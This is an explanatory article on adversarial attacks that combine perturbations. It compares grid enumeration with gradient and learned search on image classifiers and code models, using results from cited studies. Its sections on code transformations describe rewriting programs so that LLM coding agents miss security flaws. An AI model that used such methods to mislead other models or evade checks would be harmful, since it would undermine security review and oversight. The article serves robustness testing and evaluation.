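# Enumerated and learned search over combinations of perturbations in adversarial attacks

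## What an attack on combined perturbations searches for

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model's output wrong. The best-known targets are image classifiers, which label pictures as, for example, "dog" or "bus". An attacker might start with a photograph of a dog that the classifier labels correctly, then rotate it by ten degrees, shift it a few pixels to the left, and move its colours slightly towards green. Each of these changes is a transformation, an operation meant to preserve the true label, and a person still sees a dog after all three. The classifier may return "cat" after any one of the changes, after some pair of them, or only after all three in a particular order.

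The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists early adversarial attacks on spam filters in 2004 and on neural networks in 2013. Much of the research since then has studied attacks that add faint noise to individual pixels. "Perturbation" covers both this noise and image transformations, and attackers can combine them.

Combining perturbations makes an attack much stronger. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) tested a standard classifier of the time that correctly labelled 76.1% of images on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 kinds of object. Changing only the hue, by whatever amount did the most damage to each image, cut accuracy to 50.9%. Adding saturation reduced it to 45.8%, rotation to 33.4%, brightness and contrast to 21.1%, and pixel noise to zero. An extra operation that can be set to do nothing only widens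 the attacker's choice, so it cannot raise accuracy if the search is good enough. But it may not fool the model on any more images, so a drop was not guaranteed, especially one this large. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) had found a similar pattern in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* when they added pixel noise to rotations and shifts. The accuracy lost to the noise and the accuracy lost to the rotations and shifts roughly added up.

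### The objective

Engstrom and colleagues define an adversarial example as a changed image that the classifier labels differently from the original but that looks similar to it. Chen, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, call these two conditions "adversary" and "fidelity", and define fidelity as whether a human can still easily identify the true class.

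To search for such an image, an attacker needs a finer measure of progress than whether the model is right or wrong. Attackers usually use the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. A common loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If the correct label is "dog", the loss is about 0.11 when the model gives "dog" probability 0.9 and about 2.30 when it gives "dog" probability 0.1. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes with each quantity the attacker can adjust, and a small step along the gradient raises the loss fastest.

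The attacker's problem is then to

maximise L(f(T(x; c, s)), y) over all pairs (c, s) in the attack space.

The original image is x. The combination c specifies which operations the attacker applies and in what order, and s holds their settings, such as the number of degrees or pixels. T applies those operations to x and returns the changed image. The model f turns that image into scores for the possible labels, and L compares the scores with the correct label y. The attack space is the set of all combinations and settings that the attack may use.

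A high loss is only a proxy for misclassification. With a thousand classes, the correct label's probability can fall to 0.3 and still be the highest. An attacker who only wants a mistake can stop as soon as the model predicts a wrong label, well before the loss reaches its maximum.

The formula contains no term for fidelity, so the attacker enforces fidelity by restricting the attack space, which takes considerable judgement. Engstrom and colleagues regard a rigorous definition of visual similarity as extraordinarily difficult, since it would require a formal account of human perception. Researchers who work with pixel noise have mostly used a distance instead, and count the changed image as similar if its pixel values stay close enough to the original ones. Chen and colleagues point out that a small distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a person to see the same thing. Rotation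 shows that it isn't necessary, because turning a picture by a few degrees changes many pixel values but not what people see in it.

With transformations, testers usually cap each setting instead. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image in each direction. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) observe in *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks, that evaluations assume the changed image keeps its label. This assumption is more doubtful for combinations than for single changes. Hsiung and colleagues set a permitted interval for each operation separately, but a picture that stays recognisable after either a strong darkening or a strong loss of contrast may not stay recognisable after both.

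The attacker searches over c and s together. The settings, s, are continuous. Changing a rotation from 10 degrees to 10.1 usually changes the loss a little, so the attacker can work out which direction increases it. The choice and order of operations, c, is discrete. There is no intermediate step between rotating first and changing the hue first, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. Hsiung and colleagues represent the order as a permutation of n operations and each strength as a number within its interval, then maximise the loss over both.

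Order can matter even for simple operations. Brightness is defined as adding a constant to every pixel value, and contrast as multiplying every value by a constant, with both results clipped to between 0 and 1. For a pixel with value 0.8, a brightness change of +0.4 and a contrast factor of 0.5, applying brightness first gives 1.2, which is clipped to 1, and contrast then reduces it to 0.5. Applying contrast first gives 0.4, and brightness then raises it to 0.8.

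The number of settings also affects how an attacker can search. Rotation and shift together have three settings, an angle, a horizontal distance and a vertical distance, so an attacker can try a grid of values. Pixel noise on a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 settings, one for each colour channel of each pixel, which is too many for a grid. Chen and colleagues cover the range between these cases by cutting an image into segments and giving each segment its own colour transformation. As the segments shrink to single pixels, the transformation turns into pixel noise.

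### Counting the combinations

The number of possible combinations depends on what the attacker allows to vary. If the order is fixed and each of n operations is either applied or omitted, there are 2^n combinations, because each operation doubles the count. Rotation, shift and hue give 2^3 = 8 combinations: the unchanged image, three single operations, three pairs and all three together.

If order matters and no operation may appear twice, the attacker has n options for the first place, n − 1 for the second, and so on through k places, which gives n!/(n − k)! sequences. Filling two places from the same three operations gives 3!/1! = 6 sequences: rotation then shift, rotation then hue, shift then hue, and the reverse of each.

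If an attacker picks one of m operations at each of T steps and may repeat operations, there are m^T possible sequences. (T here is the number of steps, not the function T in the objective.) Three operations over two steps give 3^2 = 9 sequences, which are the six above plus the three that apply the same operation twice.

The number of candidates grows quickly beyond these small cases. The largest attack that Hsiung and colleagues ran used six operations, which have 6! = 720 possible orders. Choosing one of ten operations at each of five steps gives 100,000 sequences. Settings multiply these totals. If the attacker tries ten strengths for each of three operations, each of the six possible orders has 1,000 versions, which makes 6,000 candidates per image. Testing them all on the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, would take 60 million runs of the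 model.

The counts give the number of tries needed to test every combination, which can be far more than the number needed to find one error. If one candidate in five fools the model, random picks succeed after five tries on average. Many combinations are also near-duplicates. For example, two rotations of 5 degrees produce almost the same picture as one rotation of 10. When the attack space is large, it is therefore worth asking how the successful combinations are spread through it, because size alone is a poor guide to which search will do best.

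### What the attacker can see

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute the exact gradient of the loss with respect to any setting that acts smoothly on the image, but not with respect to the discrete choice c. In a black-box attack, the attacker never sees the model's weights or gradients. Intermediate cases, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights, are called gray-box. A black-box attacker's options depend heavily on what the model returns.

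The attacker learns the most from each query when the model returns scores. If a two-degree rotation lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.90 to 0.84, the attacker learns that rotation is worth pursuing, even though the label has not changed. If the model returns only labels, the attacker sees "dog" both before and after the rotation and learns almost nothing until the label flips. Many commercial services fall in between, returning scores for a few top labels.

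More feedback does not always produce a stronger attack, because existing methods do not always exploit it. Suya and colleagues built an attack that used the top label's score and allowed it up to 100,000 queries per attempt, but an attack that used only the label mostly beat it. Since an attacker who has scores can always ignore them, the result shows that methods for using the top label's score are still immature.

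Each trial against the target uses part of the query budget, the number of times the attack may query the target model. Providers charge for queries and limit their rate, and a stream of nearly identical pictures may look suspicious. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Testing all 6,000 candidates listed above would exceed such a budget.

In the most restrictive setting, the attacker cannot query the target at all before the attack. Instead, the attacker finds an input that fools a surrogate, a model the attacker controls and uses in place of the target, and sends that input to the target hoping it works there too. Transferability is how often an input made to fool the surrogate also fools another model. Suya and colleagues explain that it depends on how closely the two models' class boundaries match and on whether the attack on the surrogate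 finds changes that are not specific to that model. The method still works on current systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) perturbed images using only publicly available models and found that the images also fooled deployed vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures.

With a surrogate model, the attacker can test as many combinations as computing time permits, so searching a long list may become feasible. However, the combination that ranks first on the surrogate may not work well on the target. Some attackers use a surrogate to find promising starting points and query the target only to refine them.

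### Local and global optima

The global optimum is the pair (c, s) with the highest loss in the attack space. A local optimum is a pair that no small permitted change improves, although a better pair exists elsewhere.

When the settings of a perturbation are continuous, an attack that follows the gradient to increase the loss can stop at a local maximum. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of several images against rotation and shift, and found many local maxima where the loss was low. Gradient ascent from a random starting point is therefore not guaranteed to reach the highest loss.

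Combinations have no natural notion of a "small change," so the designer of the search has to define one. Suppose the search may replace one operation at a time, and it currently holds rotation followed by hue. If every such replacement lowers the loss, the search stops there, even if shift followed by saturation would do far more damage, because reaching that pair takes two replacements and the first would lower the loss. If the search may replace both operations at once, rotation followed by hue is no longer a local optimum. Allowing a jump to any combination makes every stopping point a global optimum, but checking all the jumps then means trying the whole list. Anyone who claims that a method gets stuck in local optima therefore has to specify which moves the method may make.

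The choice of combination and the choice of settings also affect each other. The best angle for a rotation alone may not be the best when a colour change follows it. A search that evaluates each combination at poorly chosen settings can discard the strongest one early.

### Why testers want the worst case

Testers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack, or the attack success rate, the share of originally correct inputs that the attack turns into errors. In the ImageNet experiment above, the fall from 76.1% to 33.4% corresponds to a success rate of about 56%. Both measures depend on the search as well as the model. A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled on that image, but a search can also miss perturbations that would fool it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy,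 and a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is.

According to NIST, stronger attacks have often broken published defences that their designers had tested against relatively weak ones, and a single team circumvented 13 such defences. This concern also leads testers to study white-box attacks, even though they are often unrealistic, because an attacker with full knowledge of the system comes closest to the worst case.

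An attack can fail because it maximises the wrong loss L, in which case more searching may not help. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined a defence against pixel noise that pairs every real class with a dummy class and counts an answer in the dummy class as an answer in the real one. AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of attacks, tried only to push each image out of its true class. The easiest way out led into the paired dummy class, where the defence still returned the right label, so AutoAttack measured the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 58.61%. Pushing images away from both classes at once lowered the figure to 29.52%.

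A reasonable objection to searching for the worst case is that real attackers seldom do so. NIST recounts a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation. A tester who wants to predict next month's error rate may learn more from a sample of such pages than from an elaborate search. Measuring how badly the model can fail still requires finding the worst case, and the attack space should include these simple techniques too.

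With either method, the tester can run only a limited number of trials. Enumeration tries every combination on a list fixed in advance. Learned search uses the results of earlier trials to adjust a sampling rule or a network, so some trials go toward learning which combinations to try later. When is each method the better choice?

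## The case for trying every combination

Enumeration works best when the tester can try every combination. It needs only the model's output labels, not gradients or scores, so it works on both hidden and open models. No trial depends on the result of another, so the trials can run in parallel and the shape of the loss doesn't matter.

Running the whole list also establishes whether any combination on it fools the model. After a failed gradient attack, a better search of the same attack space might still have succeeded. Another laboratory that runs the same list on the same model, with the same image-processing code, will get the same result without having to match a random seed or tune a search procedure.

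### A grid of 775 rotations and shifts

The best-known evidence for enumeration comes from experiments that Engstrom and colleagues ran on image classifiers in 2017. They rotated each image by up to 30 degrees either way, then shifted it by up to about a tenth of its size. The largest shift was 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and 24 pixels on ImageNet. Their grid combined 31 angles, two degrees apart, with five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, which makes 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 versions of every image.

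The researchers compared the grid with gradient ascent, which had been the most successful method for pixel noise. A rotated pixel rarely lands exactly on another pixel's position, so the software blends the values of neighbouring pixels. This blend changes gradually, so an attacker who can see inside the model can compute how the loss changes with the angle and the two shifts. The gradient attack started from random settings and took 200 steps in the direction that increased the loss, with a step size of 1% of each setting's range.

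The third method, worst-of-k, draws k random settings and keeps the one on which the model does worst. With k = 1 it is a single random transformation, and as k grows it approaches a grid search. Engstrom and colleagues used k = 10. Normally trained models had the following accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
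| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 settings | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Grid search did by far the most damage on all three benchmarks. The gradient attack did surprisingly little, even though it had full access to the model. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it was about as harmful as one random transformation.

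The difference in compute doesn't explain the difference in results. A gradient step takes one run of the model and one backward pass to compute the gradient, which requires roughly as much compute again. The 200 steps take about as much compute as 400 runs, around half as much as the grid. Worst-of-10 took ten runs and still beat the gradient attack everywhere. However, the comparison puts gradient ascent at a slight disadvantage because the attack had only one starting point. An attacker could start from ten random points and keep the worst image seen along the way, which should do at least about as well as worst-of-10. The experiment shows that following the gradient added little to a random start, but a better-designed gradient attack might have closed some of the gap.

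A weak search can also rank models in the wrong order. Engstrom and colleagues tested an MNIST model trained to resist pixel noise. Under the gradient attack, it looked slightly more robust to rotations and shifts than the normal model, with 81.23% accuracy against 79.84%. Under the grid search, it was far less robust, with 1.20% against 26.02%. They also tested an ImageNet model trained on randomly rotated and shifted images. The grid search cut its accuracy from 65.96% on unchanged images to 32.90%, but it scored 66.05% under the gradient attack, so a tester using only that attack might have concluded that the model was robust.

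The grid also showed how much combining rotations and shifts mattered. On MNIST, shifts alone reduced the normal model's accuracy to 89.80% and rotations alone reduced it to 70.98%. Even if these attacks fooled the model on entirely different images, their losses would add up to only about 38 percentage points. Combining them lowered accuracy by 73 points, so the model classified at least 35% of the test images correctly under every rotation and every shift tried separately and misclassified them only when the attacker used both.

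Shifting an image can push part of the object out of the frame and remove evidence the classifier needs, but this cannot be the main reason the attack works. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by adding a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and retraining the models on the bordered images. The grid still reduced accuracy from 91.81% to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.60% to 15.38% on ImageNet.

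### Why following the gradient failed

With pixel noise, earlier researchers had found that gradient ascent from different starting points usually reaches maxima of similar, high loss, so it matters little which one the attacker reaches. With rotations and shifts, gradient ascent can end at a maximum with much lower loss than others, because many of the local maxima that Engstrom and colleagues plotted had low loss. The MNIST plots had fewer local maxima but contained large flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero and gives the attacker almost no direction to follow.

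They suspected that the small number of settings makes this worse. An attack on pixel noise can adjust many thousands of values, so a point that is a maximum along some directions can often still be improved along others. With only one angle and two shifts, there are few other directions to try. This explanation fits the results, but the plots cover only a handful of images and two settings at a time, so they illustrate the cause more than they prove it.

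The angles that fooled the ImageNet models were also scattered. A model might misclassify a picture at 8 degrees, classify it correctly at 12 and fail again at 20. A tester therefore can't look for the angle at which errors begin and assume that everything below it is safe. Searching a grid works even when failures are scattered because it doesn't require assuming where they lie.

The number of failures per image helps explain why ten random tries did so well. Engstrom and colleagues found that on most images only a small share of the grid points fooled the model, but on a significant minority the share was 20% or more. If a fraction p of the settings fool the model, the chance that at least one of ten random picks succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^10, which is 89% when p is 20% but only about 10% when p is 1%. If only one of the 775 points works, ten picks find it 1.3% of the time. A tester picking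 at random with replacement needs about 2,300 picks for a 95% chance of finding it, while going through the list takes at most 775.

A tester can have both advantages by shuffling the list and stopping at the first error. Vulnerable images then take a few queries, and only the resistant ones take all 775. Even the full grid takes fewer queries than the 1,000 that, according to NIST, recent black-box attacks typically need.

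### Later tests

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, repeated the comparison with the same 775-point grid. One of their CIFAR-10 models scored 91.83% on unchanged images, 89.87% under a gradient attack and 69.74% under the grid. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 68.87%, 65.56% and 37.87%. They had trained these models on transformations found by gradient ascent, which may have made the gradient attack look especially weak. Still, anyone who relied on that attack would have overestimated the models' robustness by 20 to 28 points.

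*Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) compared the grid with a search that learns from its trials. On a different MNIST network with the same ranges of rotation and shift, the grid reduced accuracy from 99.05% to zero. Worst-of-10 reduced it to 27.19%. A simple evolution strategy, which moves its random samples towards the most harmful settings found so far, reduced it to 37.61% after ten trials and 37.87% after a hundred. The grid used many more trials than either method, but worst-of-10 used the same number as the shorter evolutionary run and reduced accuracy further. Barbany Mayor designed the evolution strategy for training, where it could reuse what it had learned about an image in earlier rounds, but an attack on a finished model has no earlier rounds to learn from.

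Exhaustive grids still expose large weaknesses in newer kinds of network. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process the patches together. They tried every whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels in each direction, a grid of 169 positions. Pixels shifted off one edge re-entered at the opposite edge. A small transformer's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.0% to 70.9%, and an even smaller one's from 70.4% to 50.9%. A single random shift had changed the small transformer's prediction on fewer than 9% of images. However, both were small research models, and the grid covered only shifts.

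Evidence on larger recent systems is less direct. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six industry-scale models from OpenAI and Meta that convert images into lists of numbers for other software to use. Nine kinds of common edit, including compression and brightness changes, altered those numbers enough for Liu and colleagues to judge the models generally non-robust. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether models can recognise that one image is a rotated copy of another. GPT-5.2 recognised 53% of such pairs for printed letters and 70% for characters from a collection of handwritten scripts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 79% and 55%. Both results make it plausible that rotations and other simple edits still cause trouble, but neither study measured worst-case accuracy over a grid.

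### Training against the worst case

To make a model robust, a developer can train it on the most harmful version of each image. Finding that version with a grid would mean running the model on every grid point each time an image is used in training. Engstrom and colleagues estimated that this could multiply training time by 100 or 1,000. They instead drew ten random transformations of each image and trained on the one with the highest loss, a method called worst-of-10. This took about six times as long as normal training.

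Under the full grid, models given worst-of-10 training reached 97.32% accuracy on MNIST, 69.17% on CIFAR-10 and 52.76% on ImageNet. Training on one random transformation per image had produced 95.79%, 58.90% and 32.90%. The gain was largest on ImageNet, where worst-of-10 training also kept accuracy on unchanged images at its normal level of about 76%. Some models improved further when they classified several random transformations of the input and returned the most common label. With this voting and worst-of-10 training together, the best accuracy under the grid was 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

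Engstrom and colleagues conjectured that a more reliable search for the worst case would make training even more effective. The later evidence is mixed. When Yang and colleagues trained on the worst of 20 random transformations instead of the worst of 10, grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by less than one point and training time roughly tripled. They also trained models on transformations found by five steps of gradient ascent. This did better than worst-of-10 training (77.8% against 75.9%) when both methods included a penalty for giving different outputs on the original and transformed images, but slightly worse without the penalty.

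Gradient ascent can supply useful training images even though it is a poor way to find the worst case. Each training image only needs to be difficult enough for the model to learn from it, and the model sees many of them. A tester who wants to know whether any setting causes an error has much more reason to try them all.

### What a grid misses between its points

A grid search tests only the combinations on its grid. In the 775-point grid, neighbouring angles are two degrees apart, and on ImageNet neighbouring shifts are 12 pixels apart. The search would miss an error at an angle of 11 degrees and a shift of 5 pixels unless the error extended to a grid point.

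Yang and colleagues estimated how much the gaps between grid points affected measured accuracy by testing some of their more robust models on a finer grid of 7,500 points, with 75 angles and ten values for each direction of shift. Accuracy fell by a further 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points. This was a small correction for nearly ten times the computation, and they kept the coarser grid. The true worst-case accuracy may be lower still, since the finer grid also has gaps.

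Sometimes a grid search misses a weakness entirely because it lies between the grid points. Michaeli and Soudry tested a version of the small transformer built so that whole-pixel shifts cannot change its prediction. Its accuracy under the whole-pixel grid was 81.3%, the same as on unchanged images. With half-pixel spacing, accuracy dropped to 78.2%, and for the smaller transformer built in the same way it dropped from 68.4% to 62.9%. For these models, all 169 whole-pixel shifts are equivalent, so the first grid in effect tested one image 169 times. The number of candidates can therefore overstate how thorough a search was.

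To rule out errors between the tested points, a tester also needs a limit on how fast the model's output can change, known as a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the score of the correct label exceeds the next-highest score by 0.30 at a rotation of 10 degrees and by 0.26 at 12 degrees. If this lead can change by at most 0.1 per degree, it can't fall below 0.18 between them, so the model is right throughout the interval. If it can change by 0.5 per degree, the lead could fall as low as −0.22 and the model might make an error, so the tester has to try 11 degrees and repeat the calculation on each half.

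It is hard to find a valid limit that is small enough to be useful. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* that computing the smallest valid constant for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Their program, GeoRobust, searches without knowing the constant. It divides the space of rotations, shifts and scalings into boxes, tests the centre of each, and splits the most promising boxes into thirds. Because it eventually splits every box, it will get as close as desired to the worst case if the loss is continuous. On ImageNet, it took a few seconds per image on average for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier.

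GeoRobust departs from pure enumeration by using earlier results to decide where to look next, which makes it faster. At worst, though, it may need as many queries as a grid. With n settings and up to D splits along each, that is 3^(nD) queries, or 531,441 for four settings and three splits. If the tester stops it early, its bound on the worst case depends on an estimated rate of change and isn't a proof.

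Formal verification replaces the estimate with a proven bound, usually on the pixels. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) samples how a pixel's value varies as the image turns or shifts, and fits straight-line segments above and below the samples. It then uses a limit on the pixel's rate of change to move those lines far enough apart to enclose every value between the samples. A verification program checks whether any image within the lines could receive a different label. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to the distortions that a moving camera produces in flat scenes, and applies it to a classifier for aircraft runways. Because the lines also enclose images that no permitted transformation could produce, the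 program may fail to certify a model that is robust.

Such gaps arise only with continuous settings. Engstrom and colleagues always rotated first and shifted second, so their 775 candidates were all settings of a single combination. Testing the reverse order too would have covered every order, but each order would still have gaps between the continuous settings tested.

Three settings are also very few, and each added setting multiplies the number of combinations in a grid. Barbany Mayor extended the MNIST attack to six settings by adding a shear, which slants the image, and separate horizontal and vertical scaling. Trying five values for each new setting would have increased the candidates per image from 775 to 96,875, so Barbany Mayor dropped the grid. This hardly mattered for a normally trained model, since the worst of ten random picks already cut accuracy to 0.16%. For a model trained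 on the worst of ten, the same attack left accuracy at 75.91%, while a hundred picks reduced it to 39.58%. Ten picks therefore greatly overstated the defended model's robustness, and the full grid that could have corrected the estimate required too much computation.

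## How a list of combinations can trap a search

Enumeration can't get stuck in a local optimum within a list that the tester finishes, though people often object that it does. A local optimum can only stop a search that moves from one choice to a neighbouring one. In enumeration, the tester records the loss of every combination on the list and keeps the highest, which is the list's global optimum. For example, the low maxima that stopped gradient ascent on rotations and shifts had no effect on the grid search.

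The objection is stronger when the full list is too long to test and the tester takes a shortcut. The tester may leave combinations off the list, drop operations that do little on their own, try only coarse settings, or tune each setting separately. The tester may also apply one combination at every step of a longer attack, or choose a combination on a surrogate model when another would work better on the target. Any of these shortcuts can make the search miss the strongest combination.

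### An example with four operations

Suppose an attacker has four operations, a, b, c and d, whose order doesn't matter, and the model makes an error when the loss exceeds 1. The losses in this invented example are as follows.

| One operation | Loss | Two operations | Loss | Three operations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | ab | 0.70 | abc | 0.68 |
| b | 0.30 | ac | 0.62 | abd | 0.66 |
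| c | 0.20 | ad | 0.60 | | |
| d | 0.10 | bc | 0.50 | | |
| | | bd | 0.40 | | |
| | | cd | 1.20 | | |

Of these combinations, only cd fools the model, although c and d are the two weakest operations on their own. This could happen if the model can recognise an object by either its colour or its texture, and so fails only when both are removed.

A greedy search starts with the best single operation and keeps adding whichever operation raises the loss most. Here it picks a, then adds b to reach 0.70. Adding c or d would lower the loss, so the search stops. Replacing one operation doesn't help either, because ac, ad, bc and bd all score below 0.70. The pair ab is therefore a local optimum for any search that adds, removes or replaces one operation at a time. To get from ab to cd, the search would have to replace both operations at once.

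A hand-made list can fail in the same way. A tester who knows that a is the strongest operation might list only the pairs that contain it (ab, ac and ad). After trying these, the tester can correctly report a maximum of 0.70, but would be wrong to conclude that no pair fools the model, because trying all six pairs finds cd.

The greedy search also takes more trials here than trying all the pairs, 11 rather than six. It tests four single operations, three pairs and two triples, then uses two more trials to check the remaining replacements. Greedy search saves trials when there are more operations. With 40 operations, there are 10,700 combinations of up to three, while a greedy search tests at most 40 + 39 + 38 = 117.

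### Combinations missing from the list

Much of the evidence on missing combinations comes from attacks on models that read computer code. A transformation rewrites a program without changing what it does, for example by renaming a variable or replacing one kind of loop with another. In *Auto-SPT*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) found that the earlier studies they compared had used only eight distinct transformations in total. They had a language model invent 20 more and write several implementations of each, then kept the strongest.

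Hooda and colleagues used combinations of these transformations to attack clone detectors, which predict whether two programs do the same thing. On a scale where 0 means the same and 1 means different, a detector based on the code model CodeBERT gave the transformed programs an average distance of 0.947 from the originals, compared with 0.243 for earlier transformations. The longer list doesn't explain the whole increase, because they also chose stronger implementations, but testing with only the eight familiar transformations had clearly made the detector look much more robust than it was.

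Hooda and colleagues also argue formally that a more diverse list permits a stronger attack. They define the diameter of a list as the greatest distance between any two versions of a program that k transformations from the list can produce. A list's diversity is its diameter divided by the average diameter after removing one transformation. Their lemma limits the strength of the best attack to at most a product of such diversity values. However, removing a transformation can't increase the diameter, so each diversity value, and therefore the product, is at least 1. Since the distance never exceeds 1, the limit holds for every list and excludes no attack, so the support for the claim comes from the experiments.

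More recently, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used perturbations as a defence in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, rewriting programs so that AI agents would find fewer of their security flaws. They built their list by extracting recurring kinds of edit, such as moving repeated statements into a shared function, from about 2,000 real changes to C and C++ programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the coding tool Codex, found the flaw in 63.3% of the original programs. The usual artificial rewrites reduced its average success to 49.7%, and the edits taken from real development reduced it to 36.8%. A tester who had tried only the usual rewrites would have overestimated the agent's robustness.

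A longer list is also harder to search. *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes a network that selects from about 20 image operations instead of generating every pixel of a transformed image because, according to the paper, the best solution may be hard to approach in the large space of possible images. The restriction makes the search easier, but the network can't find transformations that those operations can't produce.

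### Coarse settings and separate tuning

Even when the right combination is on the list, the tester may try it at the wrong settings. On a ResNet-50 classifier, Wang and colleagues compared grid search and random picks with their program GeoRobust, which repeatedly subdivides the space of settings. They allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling of up to 10%. The classifier's accuracy was 74% on unchanged images and as follows under each method.

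| Search | Rotation | Shift | Scaling and shift | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRobust | 58% | 57% | 57% | 46% |
| Grid | 58% | 59% | 57% | 46% |
| Random picks | 58% | 59% | 60% | 49% |

The grid missed some harmful shifts that GeoRobust found, although the difference was only two percentage points. Random picks were slightly less effective when the attack could scale as well as shift, and accuracy under attack rose from 59% to 60%. The larger attack space includes every shift with no scaling, so its true worst case can't be milder. The rise must come from the search, which spread its picks over more settings.

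Finer settings matter most where the output changes abruptly. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) applies GeoRobust to a system that locates key points on an object in a camera image and uses them to calculate the object's position and orientation. For some arrangements of key points, such as when they all lie in one plane, the calculation can become very sensitive to small changes. The paper's theoretical guarantee therefore excludes these arrangements, and a coarse grid could easily miss an error near one of them.

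Tuning settings one at a time can trap a search at a local optimum, even on a grid. Suppose a rotation of 10 degrees with a shift of 2 pixels gives a loss of 0.5. Changing only the angle to 20 degrees or only the shift to 8 pixels lowers the loss to 0.4, but changing both raises it to 1.1. A tester who tunes the angle first and then the shift keeps the starting settings, while one who tries all four pairs finds the error at 20 degrees and 8 pixels.

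### Dropping operations that look weak

A tester with many operations may test each one alone and combine only the strongest. In the four-operation example, keeping the best two leaves only a and b. This method can discard an operation that is useful only in combination. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) reports a real case in seq2seq, a model that predicts a function's name from its code. One transformation unrolled a loop by one step, writing out its body an extra time. Alone, it had no effect on the model's score, but it made other transformations more harmful when combined with them.

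Every perturbation can also be weak when applied alone. *CodeMorph* (2025) reports that accuracy on its code tasks was still 94.3% after a single perturbation. For one sample program, moving an assignment would not have been effective, and two successive changes to the if-statements were more suitable. A ranking of single operations would therefore have depended on which programs the tester used.

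Combining transformations can still lower current agents' success much more than using one alone. Zhu and colleagues found that combining two or three transformations could reduce GPT-5.6 Sol's success to 20.0%. The most effective combination lowered success by a further 40% relative to the most effective single transformation.

A beam search reduces the risk of dropping an operation too early. Hooda and colleagues used a version that applies every available transformation to each candidate in a small set, discards invalid programs, and keeps the best few for the next step. In the four-operation example, a beam of two keeps a and b and misses cd. A beam of three also keeps c and so finds cd, but it tries all six pairs in the process, which is no less work than listing them.

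### Fixed schedules and the wrong model

Some attacks build up pixel noise over many steps on a surrogate model. At each step, the attacker transforms the image before computing the gradient, so that the noise depends less on the details of that model. An attacker who compares ten combinations of transformations, applying each one unchanged through ten steps, has tried 10 of 10^10 possible schedules. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) observes that the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the number of steps. The best schedule may use different combinations early and late, and comparing the ten fixed ones would then miss it.

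Using a surrogate creates a different problem, because the surrogate's global optimum may be a poor choice against the target. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested each of their transformations on seq2seq and on code2seq, a second model trained for the same task. They measured performance by F1, a score that rises when a model predicts the right words in a name and falls when it predicts wrong ones. The most harmful single transformation for seq2seq wrapped the function in error-handling code, which lowered its F1 by 9.4 points. The same change lowered code2seq's F1 by 7.8 points, while inserting a print statement lowered it by 10.2. Adding dead code, which never runs, was the second most harmful transformation for seq2seq at 7.7 points but lowered code2seq's F1 by only 2.9.

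Zhu and colleagues found an even less favourable case with Claude Sonnet 5. One of their transformations raised the model's success rate at finding flaws from 16.7% to 26.7%, although another reduced it to zero. Such gains appeared in only three of the six pairings of model and coding tool, and those three all used Anthropic's Claude Code. A programmer who tested the transformation only on the other three would not have learned that it could help an agent.

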